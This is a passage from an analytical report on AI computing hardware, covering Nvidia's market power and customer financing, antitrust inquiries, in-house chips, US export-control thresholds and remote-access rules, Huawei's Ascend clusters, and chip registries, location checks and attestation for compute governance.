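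Nvidia can also influence buyers by selling GPUs, processors, network links and software together as complete racks. There is a technical reason for this, since the parts have to work closely together, but it makes it harder for another company to sell a better switch or processor on its own. Nvidia has now agreed to buy Hugging Face, according to secwatch.observer. Amazon relies on Hugging Face's model libraries to make Trainium easier to use, so the purchase would put software that helps Nvidia's rivals under Nvidia's control. Nvidia could keep supporting other chips as before, but it would decide which chip gets new features first.

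Nvidia also finances its customers. Its July filing lists \$99 billion of equity investments and commitments to invest another \$25 billion. In the first half of the fiscal year it spent \$42 billion on shares, equal to 24 per cent of its revenue. Not all of that money went to customers, but some of what did probably came back as GPU orders. This makes demand for Nvidia's chips look more independent of Nvidia than it is. However, an investment from Nvidia may be the only way for a young company that cannot get bank loans to buy enough chips to compete.

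Nvidia instead promises some newer clouds that it will rent their capacity if nobody else does. The clouds buy Nvidia's equipment under these agreements, which are worth \$36 billion and usually last six years. Suppose, for illustration, that Nvidia promises \$2 per GPU-hour. If no outside customer appears, Nvidia pays the \$2, so a lender can count on at least that income. If a customer offers \$3, the cloud can accept, and Nvidia's obligation shrinks. Under certain conditions, Nvidia also receives part of the revenue. Wallstreetcn reported in late August that Nvidia had stopped exchanging financing for a share of revenue, after critics compared the company to a central bank for AI.

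Financing of this kind spreads ownership more widely but leaves the new owners dependent on Nvidia for chips, credit and sometimes customers. Some also rely heavily on one customer. Sean (2026) reports in *Customer Concentration, Explained* that in the September quarter a single customer supplied 30 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue, and another customer supplied 33 per cent of Nebius's. If such a customer left, the cloud company would need Nvidia's help even more.

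Exclusivity is the clearest way financing can restrict access. Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus will leave OpenAI little room there for Jalapeño, even if Jalapeño turns out to be the better chip.

### What competition authorities have alleged

China has made the most serious public finding against Nvidia's conduct. In September 2025, its State Administration for Market Regulation announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the country's antimonopoly law. The case concerns Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a network equipment maker. China approved the deal in 2020 on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese buyers on fair terms and not force them to buy GPUs and network products together. The regulator did not explain how Nvidia had broken the law, and it continued its investigation. Nvidia said it complied with the law in all respects. By then, US export controls barred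 Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, so it may have been unable to meet some of the conditions without breaking US law. The announcement also came during trade talks between the US and China, which makes it harder to judge the case on its merits.

In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, whose processor designs many of Nvidia's competitors use, arguing that Nvidia could use Arm's technology to hold those competitors back. Nvidia abandoned the purchase in 2022. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Justice Department was investigating complaints that Nvidia made it hard to switch suppliers and penalised buyers who did not use its chips exclusively. Nvidia denied receiving a subpoena and said that it won on merit and that customers were free to choose.

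The French competition authority searched Nvidia's offices in 2023. In a 2024 opinion, it named the industry's dependence on CUDA as a risk and expressed concern about Nvidia's investments in cloud providers such as CoreWeave. In December 2024, the European Commission unconditionally approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software shares out work among GPUs. The Commission concluded that customers would still have other software to choose from, although Nvidia probably held a dominant position in data-centre GPUs, which is legal in the EU unless a company abuses it.

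The benchmark results are good evidence that many customers chose Nvidia's GPUs because they were better, at least until recently, and these cases do not establish that Nvidia gained its position unfairly. It would be more useful for a regulator to ask whether Nvidia now keeps customers by means other than quality, such as exclusive sites or threats over allocation. Nvidia's July filing describes only shareholder lawsuits in detail and mentions government inquiries without naming them, which suggests that no authority was then pursuing a major case against it in court.

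### In-house chips move control to the clouds

When a developer rents Nvidia's GPUs from a cloud provider, Nvidia and the provider each have some control over the developer's access, because Nvidia can refuse to supply the provider and the provider can refuse to rent to the developer. But the developer can look for the same GPU at another provider and run its software there with few changes. If the developer rents Google's TPUs instead, Google controls both the chip and most of the places where it is available, so Nvidia loses influence and the developer has fewer alternatives.

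A successful in-house chip can therefore lower concentration among designers without changing who owns the computing power. If Google replaced enough GPUs to cut Nvidia's share from 60 to 50 per cent, Nvidia's contribution to the designer index would drop from 3,600 to 2,500, but the five largest owners would still have 71 per cent of the world's computing power. They might gain, because cheaper chips would let them charge less than clouds that pay Nvidia's margin.

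Few other companies can design their own chips, because few need enough of them to recover the design cost. OpenAI has designed one and Anthropic may try, but both are among the best-funded companies in the world. Wallstreetcn reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had hired the founder of Google's TPU business and had considered buying the chip start-up MatX for \$7 billion. Universities and small developers will continue to rent chips.

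For now, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. The table lists some of their main commitments. The dates show when each commitment was announced or reported, and later deals have increased some of the totals.

| Developer | Chips | Commitment | Operator or landlord | Does it also develop AI models? |
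|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | TPU | More than a million chips (2026) | Google, at least in part | Yes |
| Anthropic | Trainium | Three campuses with over 1.3 gigawatts (2025) | Amazon | Yes |
| Anthropic | Nvidia GPUs | \$30 billion of cloud services, with up to a gigawatt of capacity (2025) | Microsoft | Yes |
| OpenAI | Mostly Nvidia GPUs | \$250 billion of cloud services (2025) | Microsoft | Yes |
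| OpenAI | Nvidia GPUs | \$38 billion of cloud services over seven years (2025) | Amazon | Yes |
| OpenAI | Nvidia GPUs | 4.25 gigawatts, leased for 20 years (2026) | SB Energy | No |

Most of these suppliers compete with their customers. Google sells Gemini, and Amazon and Microsoft also develop their own models. When capacity is short, each must decide whether chips go to its own researchers or to a rival renting them. A cloud provider can also learn how fast a rival is growing from how much capacity the rival orders. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff warned that partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers could limit other companies' access to computing power, make it costly for the developers to switch providers, and give the providers sensitive information about the developers.

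Chip suppliers also depend on their customers. Anthropic uses over 70 per cent of the Trainium chips that Amazon has installed, so Amazon would struggle to fill that capacity if Anthropic left. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic and would lose money if it failed. Using TPUs, Trainium and GPUs gives Anthropic protection that OpenAI, which relied more heavily on Nvidia, lacked in 2025. But maintaining kernels for three kinds of chip is expensive, and Anthropic cannot move a large workload unless another cloud has spare capacity, which is rare in a shortage. Its alternatives are more useful for negotiating the next contract than for leaving the current one.

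### The case against concentration, and the case for it

The economic objection to concentration is that everyone who uses AI helps to pay Nvidia's high margin. But part of that margin funds research that has produced large improvements with every generation, so a lower margin would have drawbacks too. The political objection, which is harder to answer, is that if a handful of executives decide who gets enough computing power to train a leading model, they have influence over science, business and defence that voters did not give them, and they can use it to resist regulation.

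People who work on compute governance, such as Sastry and colleagues, see an advantage in this concentration, because a government can deal with a few companies more easily than with thousands. A reporting rule that applied only to the five largest owners would cover 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power. These companies have lawyers, auditors and assets that a court can seize, and they cannot easily hide a data centre that draws a gigawatt. The same researchers also warn that badly designed compute governance could itself centralise power.

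Concentrated ownership helps regulators only up to a point. If the ownership shares of late 2025 still held in May 2026, companies outside the five largest owners had the equivalent of about 5.8 million H100s, enough for 58 clusters of 100,000 each. Regulators know some of these companies well, including CoreWeave and xAI, but Epoch AI has no complete list of the rest. The five largest owners are all American, so concentration gives the US government a few companies to regulate, while most other governments have to rely on US cooperation or on the data centres within their own borders.

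A small group of companies can also be hard to hold accountable. A regulator may hesitate to punish five firms if it depends on them for information and its government depends on them for computing power. Banking has a similar problem with institutions that are too big to fail.

The two views conflict less once we separate chip designers from data-centre owners. Nvidia's margins and its power to decide who gets chips come from there being few designers, whereas a rule that requires data-centre owners to report large training runs relies on there being few owners. If AMD, Google and Amazon all sold competitive chips to the same five companies, buyers would pay less and the regulator would still have five owners to question. The regulator would lose some control over sales because it would have to watch more sellers, and it would need to understand more kinds of chip.

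Spreading ownership more widely has a drawback, because each new large owner is another company to inspect. A government could also limit owners' power over access by requiring clouds that rent scarce chips to competing AI developers to offer them the same terms as their own divisions. Telecoms regulators have long required network owners to treat rivals this way. The rule would be hard to enforce, since a cloud could blame almost any delay on a shortage of power or equipment. But with only a few clouds to examine, a regulator could compare how long each one's own researchers and its outside customers wait for new chips.

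## How do export controls use dependence on a few chip suppliers?

The United States can deny other countries advanced AI chips because almost every company that makes them depends on American designs, software or machines. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon are American, so US law applies to them directly. TSMC is Taiwanese, but its factories use American equipment and its customers use American design software. The US therefore claims jurisdiction over many chips that never enter the country, under the foreign direct product rule. A foundry that ignored the claim could lose the equipment, spare parts and software it needs. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports need a licence and who gets one.

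Because so few companies make good AI chips, a buyer refused by one can't simply go to another. It has four alternatives: buying weaker chips that the rules don't cover, renting chips in another country, smuggling chips, or using chips made in its own country. Since 2022 the bureau has written most of its rules to close off one or another of these.

### The formula

The first broad controls, introduced in October 2022, covered advanced chips, computers containing them, and chipmaking equipment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). A chip needed a licence for China only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly but had almost the same arithmetic speed. A year after the first controls, the Bureau's *Implementation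 of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the test with simpler thresholds that ignored data exchange speed.

These thresholds rest on a measure called total processing performance:

total processing performance = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation is one multiplication followed by one addition. Specification sheets count it as two operations, so the formula equals the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in each input. Without the bit length, a designer could raise a chip's score by quoting its speed on shorter numbers. If the result varies by number format, the highest one counts. The speed must be for dense matrices.

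The main threshold for data-centre chips is 4,800, as set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A chip reaches it by performing 300 trillion sixteen-bit operations or 600 trillion eight-bit operations a second. The table shows the calculation for five chips.

| Chip | Peak speed, trillion operations a second | Bits | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second |
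|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 16 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 16 | about 15,800 | 3.35 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2,500 | 8 | about 20,000 | 4.9 |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | 13,400 | 4 | 53,600 | 15.4 |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 8.0 |

eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* (2026), the government's running online edition of the list, still had the 4,800 threshold in August 2026. The bureau issued another large rule in November, but neither its summary nor the account of it by the law firm Morrison Foerster mentions a new threshold.

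The 2023 rule sets lower performance thresholds for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area, which stops companies from avoiding the controls by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones. It measures this by performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. A chip needs a licence for China if its total processing performance is at least 2,400 and its density is at least 1.6, or if its performance is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the rule, with total processing performance just below 2,400. Its die measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 2.9, just below the 3.2 limit.

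The H20 was better than its score under the export controls suggests. It has 15 per cent of the H100's total processing performance but 19 per cent more memory bandwidth. Bandwidth limits how fast a chip generates replies, so the H20 could in principle serve a single user faster than the H100, which Nvidia was not allowed to sell in China. The scoring formula was a reasonable guide to performance in training and prompt processing, but a poor one for inference, which now uses much of the industry's computing power.

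### H20 and H200 sales to China

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all, because of its memory and link speeds. Nvidia took a charge of \$4.5 billion, largely for chips it could no longer sell. The government changed its mind in July, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

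JD Supra reports that President Trump announced a larger change on 8 December 2025, allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 and AMD to sell its MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so its total processing performance is almost seven times the H20's.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Until then the bureau had presumed that it would deny such applications. It now considers them case by case if a chip scores below 21,000 and has less than 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. The MI325X scores about 20,900, so the bureau appears to have drawn the line just above a product it wanted to allow. It also added conditions:

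- The chip must have been commercially available in the US when the rule came out.
- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of the number shipped to customers for use in the US.
- The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from American users.
- An independent laboratory in the US must test samples from every shipment.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users with parent companies in China and several other countries.

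The revised license review policy applies only to exports from the US. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that shipments to China from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial, so a chip made in Taiwan has to pass through the US first to qualify.

The volume limit could still allow China to receive a lot of computing power. If Nvidia had shipped a hypothetical one million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send up to 500,000 to China. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued in a bureau statement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

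Even when the US government licenses a sale, a government that wants to end its dependence on American chips can stop its companies from buying them. Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had described China as rejecting the H200.

### In-house chips and the cloud

The controls apply to in-house chips as much as to GPUs. The list's explanatory notes include TPUs and application-specific integrated circuits, the usual industry term for custom designs like OpenAI's Jalapeño. Whether the controls cover a chip depends on its performance and whether it was designed or marketed for data centres. Jalapeño's score is 11 times the threshold. Its eight-bit speed alone would give it a score of 27,200. That score and its memory bandwidth are both too high for the case-by-case policy of January 2026, so an application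 to send it to China would face a presumption of denial.

Amazon's Trainium3 beats Nvidia's GB300 on cost in AgentX, yet its score of about 20,000 and its memory bandwidth of 4.9 terabytes a second are both within the January limits. The volume cap would probably still stop Amazon from using the policy. The cap is half of the chip's shipments, which would be zero because Amazon does not plan to sell the chip until 2027.

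These rules all concern the movement of hardware, but most users of in-house chips rent them and never take possession. Many Chinese users of Nvidia's GPUs also rented. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence to receive controlled chips, as guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in May, but it could rent the same chips from a local data centre. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) names Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, as one suspected seller of such access.

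The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed most of this gap on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that controlled chips will go to a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre operator that takes on such customers later also needs a licence, and operators that already served them have until 17 February 2027 to get one.

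"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across one data centre or several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Dividing by each chip's score gives the number of chips that a data centre could rent out before it needed a licence:

| Chip | Score per chip | Chips below the 12 million limit |
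|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | about 760 |
| Trainium3 | 20,000 | 600 |
| Jalapeño | 53,600 | about 220 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 60,000 | 200 |

Trainium3 roughly matched Blackwell Ultra's hourly output in AgentX, so a Chinese customer could get about three times as much inference from Trainium3 as from Blackwell Ultra before anyone needed a licence. This matters little at 600 chips, since frontier training takes tens or hundreds of thousands. But a higher limit would make the error larger, and any rule that compares chips by peak speed will be affected by it. Customers could also try to spread their rentals over many unlinked data centres.

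A larger gap is that the rule appears not to restrict how many chips in US data centres a Chinese company can rent from abroad. The rule applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, and its summary refers to overseas data centres. When a Chinese company rents Google's TPUs in Iowa, the chips stay in the US. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which posts or products to show, wherever the chips are. That exemption will be hard to check because the same chips can usually run a language model.

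In-house chips could make remote access easier to control. Once Nvidia has sold a GPU, the buyer can resell or move it, and the US government has to detect that. Google keeps its TPUs in data centers that it or a known partner runs, and it can cut off a customer within minutes. A government that relies on Google's control has to trust the company to identify its customers and spot shell companies that rent for others. A location check built into the chip would confirm where the chip is but not who is using it.

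The November rule also strengthens the largest American clouds. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts companies with American headquarters if the exporter files reports. Google can install TPUs in Malaysia under this exemption, whereas a Malaysian cloud needs a licence to buy GPUs. The bureau treats some governments more favourably. In July, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) let the United Arab Emirates' government and approved companies there obtain advanced chips without a licence.

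These measures replaced the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, on terms that varied by country. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

### Machines, memory and foundries

Denying China chips would have little lasting effect if Chinese factories could make equally good ones, so the US also restricts what those factories can buy. The 2022 controls stopped American equipment and expert help from going to Chinese plants that make logic chips at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or below. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship its extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to China. These machines print a chip's finest features in a single exposure. Without them, China's leading foundry, SMIC,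 has to print the same features in several exposures on older machines, which takes longer and produces more defective chips.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of equipment to its export controls. The memory control covers any stack that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A typical stack from the generation before HBM3E delivers 800 gigabytes a second from about 120 square millimetres, or 6.7 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, more than three times the limit. The control does not cover memory that a manufacturer has packaged with a processor, because the processor has its own threshold. Each H20 that Nvidia sold to China therefore included 96 gigabytes of memory that Chinese chip makers could not legally import separately.

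Another route was through TSMC. In 2024, analysts found that Huawei's Ascend chips contained processor dies that TSMC had made for a different Chinese company. TSMC may not have known where the dies were going, since a chip's layout doesn't show a foundry what the customer plans to do with it. Under the bureau's January 2025 rule, a foundry or packaging company must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless it can establish otherwise. One way to do so is with a statement from a bureau-approved designer. A foundry can also package the chip itself outside China and show that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors, which is too few for a leading accelerator.

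November's rule left designers in countries that need a licence for advanced chips with fewer of these options. None of this hinders American in-house programmes, because TSMC needs no licence to ship their chips to the US. A Chinese company that designs a good chip still can't have the best foundry make it without a licence.

### Huawei's chips and clusters

Huawei's Ascend chips are China's main alternative to Nvidia's GPUs. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, joins two dies in one package and performs about 780 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second. Its total processing performance is about 12,500, or 79 per cent of the figure for the H100, which Nvidia began selling in 2022.

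Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. SemiAnalysis compared its CloudMatrix 384 system with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 in April 2025:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 |
| Sixteen-bit peak, quadrillion operations a second | 300 | 180 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 1,229 | 576 |
| Power, kilowatts | 559 | 145 |
| Trillion operations per joule | 0.54 | 1.24 |

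Huawei's system was faster than Nvidia's, but it used 2.3 times as much energy per operation. A site with 100 megawatts of GB200 racks has about 50,000 GPUs. Matching its peak speed would take about 159,000 Ascend chips and 231 megawatts. At an assumed 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra power would cost \$69 million a year. The GPUs alone would cost \$2 billion at \$40,000 each, so a buyer that can't get them could afford the electricity. China also adds generating capacity quickly. Getting enough chips would be harder. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, so matching the site would have used about 80 per cent of them.

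Newer clusters are much larger. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, describes Atlas clusters that join 15,488 chips through optical links and reach 120 quintillion operations a second, or about 7.7 quadrillion per chip. If that figure is for four-bit numbers, which is likely because it is so high, each chip is about half as fast as a Blackwell Ultra and just over a fifth as fast as a Rubin. About 3,400 Rubin GPUs would then match the cluster's peak speed. The gap would probably be wider in real work, because a cluster with more chips has to move more data between them and has chip failures more often.

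In 2025 Huawei's researchers reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion weights, on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30 per cent of peak arithmetic speed. That is a respectable result, since Amazon's target for such models on Trainium3 is about 40 per cent. But Huawei knows its hardware better than any customer does. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, had failed to complete a training run on Ascend even with Huawei's engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Ascend for inference, which was the easier job on Trainium too.

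Other Chinese designers are advancing. Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller GPU company, reported that its Tiangai 300 outperformed Nvidia's H200 on metrics the company chose, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026). Even if the result is accurate, it puts the chip level with a Hopper GPU that had reached customers about two years earlier. Nvidia was already shipping Vera Rubin by the time Iluvatar reported the result.

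Chinese AI developers have begun in-house chip programmes for some of the same reasons as OpenAI. DeepSeek started planning an inference chip in about mid-2025, and Zhipu (Z.ai) was in early talks with Chinese chip designers in July 2026. An analyst quoted in *Why Chinese AI labs like DeepSeek and Zhipu are looking beyond models* (Chen, 2026) says the main motives are a closer fit between hardware and software and lower long-term costs.

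A Chinese developer can't freely buy Nvidia's newest GPU, so to be worth building, its own chip only has to beat Huawei's Ascend or whatever else it can obtain. But it still needs a factory to make the chip, and Sohail (2026), in *DeepSeek Looks To Sidestep Huawei As It Begins In-House AI Chip Journey*, expects DeepSeek to be limited to SMIC's 7-nanometre process. Huawei depends on SMIC too. If SMIC's lines are full, making chips for DeepSeek means making fewer for Huawei, and China gains computing power only if DeepSeek's design gets more work out of each wafer than Huawei's.

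### Have the controls preserved a lead?

Supporters of the controls say they protect an American lead in computing power. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed November's rule for this reason in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025, arguing that they had cost American companies a huge market and pushed Chinese customers and government money towards Huawei.

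Production figures support the claim of a lead. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026. Each is equivalent to 79 per cent of an H100, so together they would equal about 470,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the world added roughly 1.25 million H100 equivalents a month between January and May 2026. Huawei's planned 910C output for the whole year would match about 11 days of that growth. Bloomberg's upper figure for all Ascend chips was 1.6 million dies, which would match about 15 days if every chip used two 910C dies.

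These figures are plans, not counts of finished chips, and they leave out Huawei's Chinese competitors. Doubling them to include those competitors would still give only about a month of world growth. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reached a similar conclusion in December 2025. He estimated Huawei's output, measured in total computing power, at about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 and 4 per cent in 2026.

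Huawei was not catching up in relative terms either. It planned to produce two to three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, depending on which estimate of its 2025 output is right, while world computing power was doubling every seven months, or growing by a factor of 3.3 a year.

China has more computing power than its own factories supply. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift* describes a single case involving \$160 million of H100s and H200s, perhaps 5,000 chips. Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad and still have the A800s, H800s and H20s they bought legally. This helps explain how Chinese developers could train models as good as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The controls have preserved a much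 larger lead in chips than in models.

The production figures don't show how much of Huawei's growth the controls caused. China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, and American companies that face no export controls are also designing their own chips. The controls probably sped up China's move to its own chips. DeepSeek began planning its chip within months of the H20 ban, and no Chinese company can now count on getting next year's American chips. But demand for Chinese chips increases supply only if Chinese factories can make more of them, and the controls on equipment and memory limit how many they can make.

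Huawei decided in September 2026 to shelve overseas sales because, according to Shilov, demand in China exceeded supply. While Huawei can sell every chip it makes, American exports take few sales from it. If Nvidia had sold 500,000 H200s to China in 2026, Huawei would probably still have sold as many Ascends as it did, and China would have had about twice as much new computing power. The same shortage weakens the warning that strict American rules would let Huawei take markets such as Malaysia or the Gulf, because Huawei had few chips to sell there in 2026.

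Nvidia's argument is stronger on software. Chinese engineers who can't get Nvidia GPUs will write kernels and find bugs for Huawei's Ascend chips instead of for CUDA. Selling H200s to China would keep some of those engineers on CUDA, even if it didn't reduce Huawei's revenue. Their work on Ascend would not make up for China's current shortage of chips, but it would make Huawei's chips more attractive to foreign buyers once Huawei had enough to export.

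The US would also have less to bargain with by then, because a threat to withhold chips works only on a buyer that still needs them. How soon that happens depends mainly on SMIC and China's memory makers. If they can't expand quickly without foreign machines, the controls could preserve the US lead for years at a modest cost to Nvidia. If they can, the US will have given up sales and influence for a shorter delay. The figures for 2025 and 2026 fit the first case better, but they cover only the early years of China's effort to replace foreign machines.

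## Can governments monitor AI computing that runs on many kinds of chip?

Governments can find and count in-house chips about as easily as Nvidia's GPUs, because the same few factories make both and most in-house chips stay in very large data centres. Finding out what the chips are computing is harder, and each new design adds to the work.

A regulator may want to know where advanced chips are, who uses them, and whether anyone is using them for a large training run. This is easier when one supplier dominates. Nvidia records its sales, so an investigator who finds a smuggled GPU has a good chance of tracing its first buyer. Nvidia also knows which cloud providers receive its newest systems, so a regulator with that information would know whose customers to check. If every large training run used the same GPU, inspectors would need only one security review and one way to convert chip-hours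 into training operations.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, explains why a developer's declaration must be complete as well as true. An inspector has to check that the developer trained its declared models as it claims, that it has accounted for all the chips in its known data centres, and that it has no hidden ones. A developer that honestly accounted for 95 per cent of a million chips could still use the other 50,000 for a secret training run.

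### Registries and location checks

A chip registry lists each advanced chip with its owner and location, and the owner has to update the entry after selling, moving or scrapping the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, which are difficult to detect. Nvidia could fill in the first entry for each GPU from its sales records. Google keeps most of its TPUs, so no outside seller would have records showing that Google had left some out of the registry.

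The regulator could instead start the registry at the factory. TSMC knows how many processors it has made for each customer, packaging companies know how many they have joined to memory, and the three memory makers know how many stacks they have delivered. Suppose Google declared a million chips of a design that uses eight memory stacks, but the memory makers had delivered 8.8 million stacks for it. Google would have to explain the other 800,000, enough for 100,000 chips. Some would be spares or packaging failures, so the check would miss a few hundred undeclared chips but could reveal an undeclared cluster. The check works equally well for GPUs and in-house chips. But most of the records are in Taiwan and South Korea, so the US would need help from those governments.

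Location verification can check registry entries, which may be false or out of date. In the usual design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip over fibre takes 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server there. Network delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. A smuggler could disconnect the chip, but a missing reply would be suspicious. To fake a location, the smuggler would have to extract the key and put it in another device near the server.

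Any chip with a well-protected key could take part in location checks, whoever designed it. But the checks add little for in-house chips that never leave their owner's data centres, because an inspector can visit and count them. The checks will matter more for Trainium3 if Amazon starts selling it in 2027, since buyers could resell it.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for advanced American chips abroad. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. The bill includes the act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays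 a Bloomberg report. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act was likely to become law with it.

The March version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) lists about four kinds the department can choose from, including on-site audits and timed location checks. Rehman objects that the audits need only be "periodic". If owners know when inspectors are coming, they can move incriminating equipment first, which is why nuclear inspectors visit at short notice.

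Another option, which suits in-house chips particularly well, is for companies to certify that they still have their chips. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) would let an American company do this periodically, provided it kept all the chips under continuous and secure control. Google could probably do this for TPUs in its own foreign data centres without changing the hardware. The regulator would then depend on Google's word, so it would still need audits or factory records to catch a false certificate.

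Nvidia opposes mandatory controls inside chips. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the company's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Nvidia argues that a hidden way to control a chip remotely would give hackers and hostile governments a target. It also has a commercial reason to object, because foreign buyers may avoid chips they think the US can track or disable. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied building any.

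The Center for AI Safety, which supports the act, replies that the text cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that hinders a chip's operation. This resolves most of the objection, because a chip can sign a location message without giving anyone the power to turn it off. Some risk remains because any new firmware code can contain faults.

The industry has also questioned whether the checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's staff had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing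 and did not respond to requests for comment.

Nvidia's products support Foster's account. In December 2025 the company announced software that lets a data centre's operator monitor its GPUs, including their location. Reuters reported that Nvidia had built a location check that uses the time GPUs take to communicate with Nvidia's servers. The software helps honest owners keep track of their chips, but installation is optional, so a smuggler can leave it out. The remaining dispute is mainly about whether a government should make such checks compulsory.

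### Proof of what a chip has run

Attestation is a signed proof of what hardware or software is running. When a chip starts up, it calculates a digital fingerprint of its firmware and signs that fingerprint with its secret key. An outside verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved versions. Nvidia has included attestation in its data-centre GPUs since Hopper.

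*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes a common framework for attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. The framework covers different kinds of hardware and defines the messages that pass between the device, the verifier and the party relying on the result. But someone, normally the manufacturer, must also vouch that a key belongs to a genuine chip. If a regulator wanted to check on Google, Google would be vouching for its own TPUs, running its own software in its own data centre. An independent laboratory could review the design, but it would have to repeat much of the work for Trainium, Maia and every other chip.

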